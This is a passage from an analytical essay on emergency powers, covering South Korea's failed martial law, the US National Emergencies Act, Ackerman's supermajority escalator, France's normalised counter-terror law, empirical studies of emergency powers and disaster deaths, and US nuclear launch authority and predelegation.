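The most useful legal feature was the Assembly's power to end martial law by a simple majority, without the president's signature or a judge's approval. If Yoon had been able to veto the resolution, the members would have had to vote again with soldiers in the building. The vote also gave the soldiers a clear reason to leave. According to CFR, an American think tank, they backed down when legislators told them the result.

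But the rule could work only if enough members reached the chamber. Haggard (2025), in *Rethinking South Korea's Failed Martial Law Declaration*, attributes the declaration's failure to the legislature's speed, to doubts within the president's party and the army, and to peaceful protest. The Constitutional Court found that legislators could vote promptly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders passively.

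The timing was partly luck. One account in The Asia Business Daily says that special forces were on standby before 7 p.m. but did not know why. Their helicopter unit assumed that this was a training exercise and would be cancelled because of the snow, so it neglected its preparations. As a result, two airborne units reached the Assembly 48 minutes late. The helicopters were delayed again when they went back for more troops. Transcripts in Kyunghyang Shinmun, a Korean newspaper, show the crew asking why nobody was boarding, and that flight left for the Assembly at 12:54 a.m., a few minutes before the vote.

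Scholars disagree about how much depended on the soldiers. *Making Sense of South Korea's Senseless Martial Law Declaration* suggests that military self-restraint may have been the only thing that stopped Yoon. The Diplomat (2025), a magazine on Asian affairs, emphasises disobedience in the lower ranks. GIGA (2025), a German research institute, gives more credit to the opposition and the crowd, and notes that significant parts of the deployed force obeyed unlawful orders. Yoon had put loyalists in important commands, and GIGA thinks a less amateurish attempt might have succeeded.

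Almost four decades of democracy had shaped what soldiers considered acceptable, so their restraint was not pure chance, but no rule guaranteed it. If the soldiers had cleared the chamber first, martial law would have had no expiry date, and ending it would have been up to Yoon. In July 2025 the Assembly amended the martial law statute to bar soldiers and police from entering its premises without the speaker's approval. A future president with an obedient army could ignore that rule too, though officers would find it harder to claim they thought their orders were lawful.

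### The US National Emergencies Act

The US Congress also gave itself the power to end an emergency by majority vote, but lost it within seven years. When it passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976, four old emergencies were still formally in force. The oldest dated from March 1933, when President Franklin Roosevelt closed the banks. The act ended the powers that rested on the old emergencies and set two limits on new declarations.

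The first limit is annual renewal. An emergency lapses on its anniversary unless, in the preceding 90 days, the president publishes a notice that it will continue and sends the notice to Congress. This is a weak sunset clause because the president both holds the powers and decides whether to renew them, and the notice can be a few paragraphs long. President Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran on 14 November 1979, ten days after militants took American diplomats hostage in Tehran. The hostages came home in January 1981, but every later president has renewed the declaration, which is now the oldest still in force. Roughly fifty national emergencies were in force at the start of 2026, most of them supporting sanctions on foreign governments, companies or individuals.

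The second limit was a vote in Congress. The 1976 act let the two houses end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which needs a majority in each house and does not go to the president. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court considered a similar power in immigration law. The House of Representatives had voted to overrule officials who had allowed Jagdish Chadha to stay in the country. The court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president, who may veto it.

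Although the *Chadha* ruling did not concern emergencies, its reasoning meant that Congress could no longer end one by concurrent resolution. In 1985 Congress replaced the concurrent resolution with a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Ending an emergency against the president's wishes now takes a two-thirds vote in each house.

In 2019 both houses of Congress voted to end the emergency that Trump had declared to build his border wall, by 245 to 182 in the House and 59 to 41 in the Senate. Trump vetoed the resolution. The House then voted 248 to 181 to override him, well short of the two-thirds required. Congress has had more success when a president no longer cared much about an emergency. In April 2023 Joe Biden signed a resolution ending the national emergency over COVID-19, about a month before he had planned to end it himself.

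The act also requires each house to consider every six months whether an emergency should end, but for decades Congress did not do so. Any member can propose a resolution to end an emergency, and the act sets deadlines in calendar days for bringing it to a vote. In March 2025 the House majority avoided voting on whether to end some of Trump's tariff emergencies by adopting a rule that the remaining days of the session would not count as calendar days.

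### Ackerman's escalator

Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, proposed a way to make continuing an emergency harder over time. He published it in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), with terrorist attacks like those of September 2001 in mind. His "supermajoritarian escalator" works as follows:

1. After a major attack, the president may use emergency powers alone for a week or two.
2. A majority of the legislature can then extend them for two or three months.
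3. The next two months require 60 per cent.
4. The two months after that require 70 per cent.
5. Every further two months require 80 per cent.

South Africa's constitution has a shorter version. A majority can extend an emergency once, and every later extension needs 60 per cent.

Suppose that the US Congress adopted Ackerman's rule and that every member voted. At the last step, an extension would need 80 of the 100 senators and 348 of the 435 representatives, so 21 senators or 88 representatives, just over a fifth of either chamber, could end the emergency by voting no. Under the current National Emergencies Act, by contrast, 34 senators or 146 representatives, just over a third of either chamber, can keep an emergency going by supporting the president's veto, even if every other member of Congress wants it to end.

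One objection is that a small minority could end emergency powers while the danger was still real, perhaps to extract an unrelated concession. Ackerman replies that politicians would be afraid to do so, because voters would blame them if another attack followed. A fifth of the members would probably refuse to renew the powers only once the danger had clearly receded. Ordinary criminal law would remain in force, and the president could declare a new emergency after a new attack. This reply is fairly convincing for attacks that come one at a time, but it does not help much with a danger that never ends.

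The opposite worry is that legislators will be too frightened to refuse. Gross points out that people tend to overestimate how likely a vivid danger is and neglect the long-term harm to liberty, especially when they expect it to fall on someone else. Legislators share these fears, so a supermajority can be surprisingly easy to get. In November 2015, six days after the terrorist attacks in Paris, France's National Assembly extended the state of emergency by 551 votes to 6. It extended it again by 489 to 26 in July 2016 and by 288 to 32 that December. Each majority would have met Ackerman's highest threshold if that were measured as a share of votes cast.

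The escalator could still have made a difference in France. Few members have reason to oppose a government that already has a majority, but a group that knows it can block an extension has more reason to demand evidence. The rule would also be stricter if it counted all members instead of only those present, since only about half of the 577 deputies supported the December extension.

Adrian Vermeule argued in *Self-Defeating Proposals* (2006) that the escalator fails as an ordinary statute, because politicians need it mainly when they panic after an attack, and then they can amend it by simple majority. A defender can reply that publicly changing the thresholds in mid-crisis would at least embarrass them. South Africa's solution is better because its thresholds are in the constitution.

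A limit on duration does not by itself make the powers acceptable. The law professor David Cole objected in 2004 that Ackerman's proposal would let the government detain people without real grounds for suspecting them. The proposal would limit such detention to 45 days and compensate the innocent, which is better than Guantánamo, but it would still imprison people who have done nothing.

### France puts its emergency into ordinary law

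Normalisation occurs when emergency measures become permanent law or routine practice. An emergency can formally end while many of its measures stay in force, as happened in France after gunmen and suicide bombers killed 130 people in and around Paris on 13 November 2015.

President François Hollande's government declared a state of emergency that night under the 1955 statute. Parliament extended it six times, and it lasted almost two years. The police carried out about 4,500 searches without a judge's warrant, and the government confined some 440 people to house arrest. Most had suspected links to terrorism, but about two dozen were climate campaigners whom officials wanted to keep away from protests during the UN climate conference in Paris.

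Hollande's successor, Emmanuel Macron, promised to end the emergency and did so on 1 November 2017. A law signed two days earlier had already made weaker versions of its main powers available at all times:

- Prefects can still have homes searched to prevent terrorism, but need a judge's approval first.
- The interior minister can still restrict suspects' movements and make them report to the police as often as once a day. They can move around at least their own town, so they can usually work and see their families.
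- Prefects can close places of worship that incite terrorism, and can set up security zones around events at risk of attack.

The government argued that France could not safely end the emergency without the new law. The law had better safeguards, and officials could no longer use these powers against climate campaigners. Critics replied that it still restricted people whom no court had convicted, partly based on intelligence that those people could not properly examine. Gross recounts that less than two weeks before the law was signed, Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, the UN's special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, had named the absorption of exceptional security powers into ordinary law as a priority for her work.

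Parliament had set the most intrusive provisions to expire at the end of 2020. It then extended them by seven months, and in July 2021 made them permanent. The individual powers were milder than in 2015, but the authorities can now use them without declaring an emergency or regularly asking parliament whether the danger has passed.

Gross describes other forms of normalisation that are harder to see. In what he calls a complex emergency, governments keep adding special rules until officials depend on them and it becomes hard to return to the earlier law. In a covert emergency, courts read a right so narrowly that the government no longer needs to suspend it.

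### The ratchet thesis

Robert Higgs, an American economic historian, argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that the US government grew through a series of crises. In his account, government expands during a war or depression and shrinks afterwards, but remains larger than it would have been without the crisis. Officials and businesses that benefit defend the new programmes, courts treat them as precedents, and the public gets used to them. The process resembles a ratchet because each crisis begins with a larger government than the last.

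Higgs cared more about what the government may do than about how much it spends, and emergency law is one of his better examples. Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917 to control commerce with wartime enemies. Roosevelt relied on it to close the banks in peacetime in 1933, and Congress approved his action three days later. In 1977 Congress restricted the act largely to wartime, but it also passed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gave presidents similar powers for peacetime emergencies.

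Critics doubt that crises explain most of the growth of government. Sweden stayed out of both world wars, yet by the end of the century its government spent a larger share of national income than the American government did. Pensions, health care and the wishes of voters would have enlarged the state anyway, so it is hard to say how much it would have grown without the crises.

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule also question the mechanism behind the ratchet thesis. If voters and legislators can expand a power when they are afraid, they can withdraw it when they are calm, and the thesis needs to explain why they usually would not. Posner and Vermeule point out that American civil liberties are stronger now than they were before most of the country's wars. A measure may also survive a crisis because it turned out to be useful, and its survival would then not be evidence of a ratchet.

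The thesis is most convincing for powers that burden a few people and that most voters never notice, such as sanctions or restrictions on suspects. Governments find it much harder to keep measures that annoy everyone. Wartime rationing in Britain and the United States ended, as did pandemic lockdowns and British identity cards. The judges who found Clarence Willcock guilty in 1951 criticised the police for routinely demanding the cards, and one of them, Patrick Devlin, warned in a passage Gross quotes that the continuing emergency could come to look like "a sort of statutory fiction". The government abolished the cards in February 1952.

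## What the evidence shows about emergency powers

British governments kept identity cards after the war because they assumed the cards did some good. Defenders of emergency powers usually rely on similar assumptions. They expect frightened people to get out of hand without firm control, wider powers to save lives, and any damage to democracy to be small or temporary. Researchers have tested these assumptions, mostly by studying storms, floods, earthquakes and COVID-19.

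### Panic and looting

Enrico Quarantelli, an American sociologist, began studying how people behave in disasters around 1950. In *The Nature and Conditions of Panic* (1954) he defined panic as fearful flight in which people lose self-control and disregard everyone else. He found that panic was rare and required special conditions, above all a belief that escape routes were about to close. In 1963 he helped found the Disaster Research Center, whose staff have since studied hundreds of disasters, mainly by interviewing people there soon afterwards. They repeatedly found that survivors looked for relatives and dug out neighbours before rescuers arrived. According to *Maladaptive behaviors in disasters*, Quarantelli also considered widespread antisocial behaviour, passivity and mass mental breakdown to be myths about disasters.

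Hurricane Katrina flooded most of New Orleans on 29 August 2005. Officials and reporters soon described murders and rapes at the Superdome, a stadium where thousands of people had taken shelter. On 31 August the mayor, Ray Nagin, ordered about 1,500 police officers to stop searching for survivors and go after looters. There were rumours of 200 bodies in the stadium, but the authorities eventually found six, none of them murder victims.

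Quarantelli and his colleagues Havidán Rodríguez and Joseph Trainor studied the response in the following weeks. They found some looting but far more improvised help. One group of friends took boats and food without permission and used them to rescue and feed their neighbours, and a police officer could easily have mistaken this for looting.

Serious disorder sometimes happens. After Hurricane Hugo hit the Caribbean island of St Croix in 1989, crowds emptied the shops and some police officers joined in. Quarantelli studied that case too, thought it exceptional, and connected it to the island's deep inequality and weak police force before the storm. *Maladaptive behaviors in disasters* adds that insurance fraud, hoarding and false claims for relief are real problems, though deploying soldiers would do little to stop them.

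This research has limits. Survivors may remember themselves as calmer than they were, and researchers cannot interview those who died. Quarantelli's definition of panic is also narrow. It excludes buying a year's supply of masks, although a hospital can run out if enough people do this.

### Elite panic and the stomp reflex

Lee Clarke and Caron Chess of Rutgers University argued in *Elites and Panic* (2008) that researchers should pay more attention to the people in charge. Officials may wrongly fear that the public will panic, they may cause panic, or they may panic themselves. Nagin's order fits the first description. The article is a theoretical argument illustrated with cases, so it cannot be used to estimate how often officials do any of these things.

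In *The 'Stomp Reflex'* (2021), Luke Kemp of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk uses the phrase for a habit of meeting every crisis by strengthening those at the top and restricting everyone else. He reports that during the pandemic 32 countries used soldiers or military orders to enforce the rules and 28 censored the internet. He argues that technology companies and intelligence agencies profit from new surveillance whether or not it works. He suggests that juries of citizens could make some emergency decisions instead.

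Kemp's evidence shows that many governments used coercion, but it does not show that leaders overreact more than the public. He himself notes that most people supported lockdowns. In two of his main examples of failure, officials did too little about the disease. Britain locked down late, and Chinese officials suppressed early reports of the outbreak.

Officials do not seem to be unusually prone to false beliefs about disasters either. *The influence of belief in disaster myths on first responders' decision-making* (Alkalai Tavori, Marciano and Adini, 2026) describes surveys in Japan and Britain in which emergency professionals believed the myths about as much as the public did, or slightly less. In an Israeli survey, police, fire and ambulance staff believed some of them more strongly than the public did. The important difference may be that officials have more power to act on false beliefs.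 For example, a mayor who believes a rumour can redirect 1,500 police officers.

The harm these beliefs do is harder to estimate. *Facilitating Collective Psychosocial Resilience in the Public in Emergencies* attributes many additional deaths to the coercive response to Katrina. This is plausible because Nagin diverted police from rescue work, but many victims had drowned before he gave the order, and it is hard to know how many others the officers would have reached. Alkalai Tavori and colleagues found 21 studies of how disaster myths influence emergency workers, 13 of them conceptual. Only one compared the tactics preferred by people who did and did not believe the myths, and it observed neither group in a real disaster.

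### From one city to the whole world

Nearly all of this research concerns disasters that struck one region while the rest of the country kept working. Survivors could expect food, doctors and rescuers from outside within days, which made it easier to share what they had. Quarantelli distinguished a disaster from a catastrophe, in which most buildings are damaged, local officials cannot do their jobs and neighbouring towns cannot help. He classed Katrina as a catastrophe, but New Orleans could still get help from the rest of the United States.

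Famines are a better guide to a long emergency without outside help. In a 1980 review of famine studies, the anthropologist Robert Dirks described a common sequence in which people are unusually generous at first, then share only with close relatives as hunger continues, and near the end may stop sharing even within families. COVID-19 was global and lasted for years without a general breakdown of order, but farms, power stations and shops kept working.

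Expecting chaos is therefore a poor reason for a government to send troops against its own citizens in the first days of a disaster. The research is much less reassuring about the risk of chaos six months into a worldwide food shortage.

### Constitutional powers and deaths in natural disasters

Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *Emergencies*, found that countries that give the executive more emergency powers lose more people in a disaster of a given size. If the executive speed that Posner and Vermeule value did save lives, these countries should lose fewer.

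The index of emergency constitutions has two scores, each from 0 to 1. One measures how easy it is to declare an emergency, based on who can declare it, who must approve it and what grounds the constitution accepts. The other measures the powers gained, which include dissolving parliament, suspending rights, taking property and censoring the press. The data cover 122 countries between 1990 and 2011 but include a country only in years when a natural disaster affected at least one in a thousand of its people, which leaves 1,511 observations.

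The statistical model predicts the logarithm of the number of people killed, controlling for the number affected by the disaster, population, income, region, type of government and other factors. The ease of declaring an emergency had no clear effect on deaths. The score for powers gained had a coefficient of 0.807, so a constitution scoring 0.2 higher is associated with about 18 per cent more deaths. Most of this association came from the power to suspend rights.

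Bjørnskov and Voigt think the most likely explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power and neglect rescue work. They also suggest that officials with wide powers may get in the way of private relief. They found no sign that countries that suffer more disasters write stronger emergency powers into their constitutions, a pattern that could have produced the result by itself.

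But the study measures what constitutions permit, and the result was the same whether or not a government had declared an emergency. This counts against the pretext explanation, because a government would normally have to declare an emergency before it could abuse emergency powers. Bjørnskov and Voigt reply that the estimates for declared emergencies are imprecise, perhaps because some governments use the powers well and others abuse them.

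Constitutions rarely change, so the finding depends mainly on comparisons between countries. The model accounts for about 79 per cent of the variation between countries but only 4 per cent of the variation within a country over time. Countries whose constitutions give the executive sweeping powers may also have worse building inspectors or more corrupt relief agencies. Such differences could also explain the finding, and controlling for income and region will not remove all of them. The study gives good reason to doubt that broad constitutional powers save lives in natural disasters, but it is much weaker evidence that they increase deaths.

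### Legal violations and COVID-19 deaths

The pandemic let researchers compare many governments facing the same virus. Edgell, Lachapelle and colleagues (2021), in *Pandemic backsliding*, used international human rights law to define seven kinds of violation:

- discriminatory measures
- breaches of rights that no emergency can suspend
- abusive enforcement, such as police beatings
- measures with no end date
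- excessive limits on the legislature
- official disinformation about the virus
- restrictions on the media

Trained coders scored 144 countries on each kind of violation for March to December 2020. They did not count a lockdown or a postponed election as a violation in itself. The combined index runs from 0, for no violations, to 1.

Edgell and colleagues found no relationship between a country's score and its reported COVID-19 deaths. If violations had helped control the disease, governments that committed more of them should have reported fewer deaths, other things being equal.

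The main weakness is that the official death figures may be misleading. A government that censors journalists and spreads disinformation scores badly on the index and can also hide deaths more easily. *Political regime, data transparency, and COVID-19 death cases* found that in December 2020 democracies had reported more deaths per million people than autocracies, with a correlation of about 0.38 between democracy scores and death rates. This could mean that autocracies controlled the virus better or that they reported fewer of their deaths. If the worst violators did hide deaths, they did worse than the finding of no relationship suggests.

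Excess mortality, the number of deaths above the level expected from earlier years, is harder to manipulate than counts of deaths attributed to a disease because it does not depend on the cause of death officials record. *Democratic quality and excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* found that countries with better democratic institutions had lower excess mortality. But those countries also tend to have better hospitals and more trust in government. In countries with poor death records, researchers have to estimate excess mortality with a model.

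Some restrictions do appear to have worked. Edgell and colleagues cite evidence from Africa that stricter limits on movement reduced infections, and Kemp accepts that lockdowns saved millions of lives. But he also cites a study in the journal *Nature Human Behaviour* that compared 20 kinds of pandemic response. Police and army interventions, surveillance and the activation of an emergency response were all among the seven least effective.

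A government can also impose a lockdown while staying within ordinary legal controls. In *Emergency Politics After Globalization* (Heupel, Koenig-Archibugi and colleagues, 2021), the political scientist Astrid Séville points out that German courts reviewed the country's restrictions and sometimes overturned them. However, *COVID‐19 and democratic resilience* notes that courts in some countries made governments withdraw useful quarantine and testing rules. The evidence suggests that governments gained little by breaking the law, though lawful responses did not always prevent the most infections.

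### States of emergency and democratic decline

*Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney 2020) studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. This increase is relative, so if the chance of erosion in a given year were 4 per cent without an emergency, it would be 7 per cent with one, and most democracies under an emergency would not erode that year.

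*When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), an earlier version of Lührmann and Rooney's paper, covered the same number of democracies over the same years but put the increase at 59 per cent. The difference suggests that the size of the effect depends a good deal on how one analyses the data. The earlier version also compared states of emergency to a fever, since they may be a symptom of a democracy's decline and also make that decline worse.

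If emergencies are mostly a symptom, then banning them would do little to protect democracy. Suppose there are 100 democracies, of which 20 have leaders who want to dismantle democracy and 80 have ordinary leaders. Emergencies make no difference to what happens, but the first group declares them more often:

| | Countries | Democracies that erode |
|---|---|---|
| Would-be autocrat, emergency | 15 | 6 |
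| Would-be autocrat, no emergency | 5 | 2 |
| Ordinary leader, emergency | 20 | 1 |
| Ordinary leader, no emergency | 60 | 3 |

Erosion occurs in seven of the 35 countries with an emergency (20 per cent), compared with five of the other 65 (about 8 per cent). A researcher who did not know the leaders' intentions would conclude that emergencies more than double the risk of erosion.

Researchers call this a selection problem, and there is evidence that it is real. In a study of unlawful emergencies, Bjørnskov and colleagues found that autocratic governments were more likely than democratic ones to break their own constitutions, and that unlawful declarations were more common after political turmoil than after natural disasters. In El Salvador, judges ruled three times during the pandemic that President Bukele had encouraged arbitrary arrests and detentions. He defied them, and in May 2021 his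 allies in the legislature removed judges who had ruled against him. A president willing to defy the courts in this way would have been dangerous to democracy even without a pandemic.

Selection can also make emergencies look harmless. *Derogations, Democratic Backsliding, and International Human Rights During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024) used weekly data on 139 countries. States where democracy was at high risk were more likely to derogate formally from the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, but those that derogated had fewer abusive and discriminatory policies than those that did not. Governments that notify the United Nations may already care more about the law, though the formal notice may also restrain them. The study also measured the risk to democracy partly by the severity of pandemic violations, so that measure overlaps with the abuses it was meant to explain.

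Researchers also disagree about how an emergency would damage democracy. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, a law review essay, tentatively concludes that terrorist attacks do so more through the growth of a repressive state and through populist politics than through emergency powers. If that is right, much of the danger would remain even with strict limits on declaring emergencies.

Bjørnskov and Voigt also looked for side effects in their study of natural disasters. They conclude that basic rights suffer more after a disaster in countries where a state of emergency is easy to declare. However, in their main table of side effects, none of the coefficients linking emergency provisions to their two human rights indices is statistically significant. They have much stronger evidence that autocracies restrict freedoms such as speech and movement more than parliamentary democracies do.

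### Did governments give pandemic powers back?

A short emergency may do little lasting harm if the government gives up its powers afterwards. The V-Dem Institute, a research centre at the University of Gothenburg that measures democracy around the world, kept tracking pandemic violations until June 2021. The policy brief *Pandemic Backsliding* (Kolvani, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2021) reports that the average violation score fell from 0.24 to 0.18.

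| Severity of violations | Countries, March–June 2020 | Countries, April–June 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 34 |
| Minor | 31 | 49 |
| Moderate | 59 | 42 |
| Major | 37 | 19 |

Courts deserve some of the credit. In March 2020 Lesotho's prime minister, Thomas Thabane, shut down parliament. The High Court ruled the shutdown illegal the next month, and parliament resumed its work. Lesotho's score fell from 0.4 to 0.1. But Kolvani and colleagues found serious restrictions on the media in 98 of the 144 countries at some point. Some of these restrictions were probably older than the pandemic, since the coders could not always separate new limits on the press from existing ones.

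A lower score may mean only that a government stopped using its powers, not that it gave them back. In Hungary, parliament let Prime Minister Viktor Orbán rule by decree without an end date in March 2020, and the government ended that emergency in June. According to *COVID-19 and shrinking civic spaces*, legal changes then let the government impose any measures it thought necessary in a future health crisis without parliament's approval. A new offence of spreading false information in an emergency stayed in the criminal code. In May 2022 Orbán declared another emergency over the war in Ukraine. Hungary's democracy had been declining since 2010, so its case fits both the view that emergencies damage democracy and the view that declining democracies abuse emergencies.

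According to Edgell and colleagues, 43 countries still had emergency measures without a time limit in December 2020. There seems to be no later global count of which governments gave up their pandemic powers, so Higgs's ratchet thesis remains untested on the largest recorded set of simultaneous emergencies. A new count could start with those 43 countries. Researchers would need to read the laws in force today, because a permanent statute can remain after a declaration is repealed, as happened in France.

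### What a convincing test would need

Emergency powers can appear deadly even if they save lives, because governments are more likely to declare an emergency over a flood that kills 5,000 people than over one that kills five. An ideal experiment would avoid this problem by giving the powers to some governments at random and withholding them from others facing the same danger. Nobody will run that experiment, so researchers have to find cases where something close to chance decided which places came under the powers.

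A German federal law of April 2021 automatically imposed a night-time curfew and other restrictions on any district where the seven-day total of new infections stayed above 100 per 100,000 people for three days in a row. Districts just above and just below that line were probably much alike, so comparing what happened to them next could test the effect of the restrictions. However, people might have behaved more carefully because they expected the restrictions.

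Even a reliable result from Germany would show only what the restrictions did. To learn whether governments need emergency powers, a researcher would have to compare places that imposed similar restrictions, some under emergency powers and others by ordinary law. The researcher would also need death counts from a source the government did not control and a record of which powers officials used, since Bjørnskov and Voigt's data show only which ones officials could have used.

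A test of how emergency powers affect democracy would have to cover the years before the emergency, to see whether democracy was already declining, and the years after it ended. Natural disasters make better cases than riots or coups because governments cannot choose when they happen. But results from natural disasters might not apply to political emergencies, where the people affected by the powers are often the government's opponents.

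### Catastrophes missing from the data

None of the emergencies in these studies was an existential catastrophe. In the natural disasters that Bjørnskov and Voigt analysed, other countries could send help and the state nearly always survived. Their result is an average over such disasters. A power to seize factories might be useless in a hundred floods but decisive in a pandemic far deadlier than COVID-19, and the average would not show this.

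The evidence of abuse probably applies to larger emergencies too. Leaders would have the same reasons to silence critics or avoid an election, and a greater danger would make it easier to persuade people to go along. But no study can establish how much abuse to expect, because even the largest emergencies on record were far smaller than one that threatened everybody.

The data are especially poor on prevention because disaster databases list only disasters that happened. If a government had used emergency powers to close a laboratory and stop an engineered virus from escaping, no one would have died, and the event would not appear in these databases.

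## Nuclear war and governments that may not survive

States have built permanent institutions for only one threat to their own existence, nuclear war, though no two sides have ever used nuclear weapons against each other. The best documented of these institutions are American. They let the president order a nuclear attack within minutes, name the people who take over if he dies, and provide bunkers to govern from and orders drafted in advance for signature.

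### From warning to launch

Only the president can order an American nuclear strike. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) draws on interviews with former officials to describe what would happen if enemy missiles seemed to be on their way. A missile from Russia would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine near the coast might take half as long, according to the Congressional Research Service.

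| Step | What happens | Usual estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines, and crews in Colorado and Nebraska judge whether the attack is real. Ground radars then check the satellite data. | Satellites: almost at once. Radars: about 10 minutes after launch |
| Conference | The Pentagon's command centre connects the president with the defence secretary and senior commanders, if it can reach them. | Can begin a few minutes after launch |
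| Decision | The president picks a prepared attack from a book that an officer always carries near him, asks for another plan, or waits. | Less than 10 minutes |
| Authentication | He proves his identity with a code printed on a card. | About a minute, including transmission |
| Transmission | The command centre sends the forces a coded message of about 150 characters. | Part of the same minute |
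| Launch | Crews check the message against codes in their safes and fire. Nobody can recall the missiles. | Land-based missiles: about 2 minutes. Submarines: about 15 |

The times overlap because the president would confer with advisers during his own ten minutes. He does not have to consult them or follow their advice.

Officers must refuse an illegal order, but the crews in the missile bunkers see only a coded message and cannot tell why the president sent it. Five crews of two control each squadron of 50 missiles, and any two crews can launch them all, even if the other three refuse.

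The president can also start the launch process without any attack. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, told Knight-Boyle that officers would then ask questions and call in senior advisers. The Congressional Research Service thinks doubts about legality would more likely lead to a changed order than to a refusal. Greg Weaver, a former Pentagon planner, considers an unprovoked launch very unlikely. He sees much less protection against a president who behaves erratically during a war, when a strike is easier to justify.

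Officials have sometimes improvised a check on a president's power to order a nuclear strike. In 1974, worried about President Richard Nixon's state of mind, the defence secretary James Schlesinger told commanders to consult him or Henry Kissinger before carrying out a nuclear order, though no law required them to follow this instruction.

Launch authority is broader than an ordinary emergency power because no statute requires a particular danger to exist before the president may use it. The laws of war still limit what the president may attack.

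### Speed and the single decision-maker

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. This rule predates the missiles that can reach the country in 30 minutes, though people usually explain it by saying that no legislature can debate and vote in that time.

Knight-Boyle shows that President Harry Truman wanted to keep the decision to use atomic bombs away from generals. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, the army's chief of staff wrote that nobody was to drop another atomic bomb on Japan without Truman's express authority. In 1948 Truman refused to hand the bombs over to the military, saying he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to use one. A National Security Council paper made presidential control official policy that September. At the time, American bomber forces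 needed 40 to 45 days to prepare for war, which would have given Congress plenty of time to vote.

Speed became the main argument for the system once the Soviet Union could strike quickly. An attacker might hope that a single strike would destroy both the American missiles and the people who could order their use. Defenders of the system argue that the president can deter such an attack only if he can respond before it lands.

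That argument applies to retaliation but not to an American first strike, which the president could usually take hours or days to decide on. Even for retaliation, the argument is weaker than it looks, because submarines at sea would probably survive an attack and could fire later. Speed matters most for land-based missiles, which an enemy can target in their silos.

William Perry, a former defence secretary, and Tom Collina therefore propose taking those missiles off alert and giving up the option to launch on warning. Weaver objects that the missiles' guidance systems often fail to restart after being switched off. He adds that in a crisis both sides would race to put their missiles back on alert, and whichever finished first might be tempted to strike.

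False alarms support Perry and Collina's argument. In November 1979 a training scenario got into the live warning system and looked like a massive Soviet attack. Because officers had a few minutes, they could check the satellites and radars. They found no missiles and called off the alert.

### What a second signature would change

Suppose the law also required the defence secretary's signature. If enemy missiles were already on their way, he would have to join the call within the same ten minutes. If he was dead, unreachable or opposed, the United States might not respond at all, and an enemy could plan for that. If the United States were striking first, waiting for him would usually do little harm.

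Knight-Boyle still opposes a second signature. Presidents appoint defence secretaries and can dismiss them, so the check might be weak, and an unelected official's veto over the commander in chief might be unconstitutional. These objections are serious, but even a secretary who can be dismissed could delay a sudden order. The requirement would do much less to stop a president who had deliberately chosen a compliant secretary.

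Two bills from 2025 take different approaches to first strikes:

- The Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act would forbid spending money on a first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. Sirota, in *How To Stop Trump From Blowing Up The World*, quotes its definition of a first strike, which covers any nuclear attack made before the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff confirm an enemy nuclear strike. Read literally, this would also stop the president from launching while enemy missiles were still in flight.
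- The Nuclear First-Strike Security Act would require the defence secretary to certify a first-strike order. Congress.wiki's *The Nuclear First-Strike Security Act of 2025* lists exceptions for war, for retaliation and for launches on warning. The exception for war leaves out the situation that worries Weaver most.

Neither is close to becoming law. The first had 26 co-sponsors in the House and seven in the Senate but had received no hearing by early 2026, according to Common Dreams' *How to Get Mad King Trump's Tiny Fingers Off the Nuclear Button*. Slovic and McDermott (2026), in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'*, argue that the war with Iran increases the risk that President Trump will use nuclear weapons unwisely. The Pentagon is "increasing [nuclear] options available to the President", according to official testimony quoted by Klippenstein (2026)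 in *Trump’s Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button*.

Other measures aim to keep machines from making the decision to use nuclear weapons. In December 2024, Congress adopted a policy that artificial intelligence must not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders. A year later, the UN General Assembly called for human control over nuclear weapons, though the United States and Russia voted against the resolution. These measures would keep a person in charge but would still allow that person to decide alone.

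### If the president cannot answer

A system that depends on one person needs a plan for that person's death. President Dwight Eisenhower authorised senior commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if they could not reach him, a practice known as predelegation. He began with air defence in 1956 and approved wider instructions in 1959.

Burr (2001) describes the safeguards in Eisenhower's instructions authorizing commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons. The instructions covered only major attacks on the United States or its forces, and the authority lasted only until a commander could reach the president or his successor. Eisenhower edited the drafts himself and planned to let only six or seven commanders read them. He thought that delegating to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out". But the instructions also allowed a nuclear response to a large conventional attack on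 American forces abroad.

The authority spread further than Eisenhower intended. Daniel Ellsberg, who studied nuclear command for the Pentagon, later reported that the Pacific commander lost contact with Washington for part of most days and had passed similar authority to his own subordinates.

By the 1960s, the standing orders, codenamed "Furtherance", required commanders to launch a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, found that this applied even if only one of them had attacked, or if the attack was conventional or accidental. President Lyndon Johnson changed the orders in October 1968, as his civilian and military advisers unanimously recommended. Commanders could then limit their response to the country responsible, and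 had to answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons.

Knight-Boyle reports that the last formal predelegation of authority to use nuclear weapons ended in 1992. But *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*, a 1998 Los Angeles Times article, cited unnamed sources who said parts of it still existed. Burr wrote in 2012 that the public record did not settle the matter.

In Britain, each new prime minister handwrites four identical "letters of last resort", one for the commander of each missile submarine. At least one of these submarines is always at sea. If its commander concludes that an attack has destroyed the British government, the commander opens the letter to read the prime minister's orders. The reported options are to retaliate, hold fire, put the submarine under an ally's command or leave the decision to the commander. Officials destroy the letters unopened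 when the prime minister leaves office.

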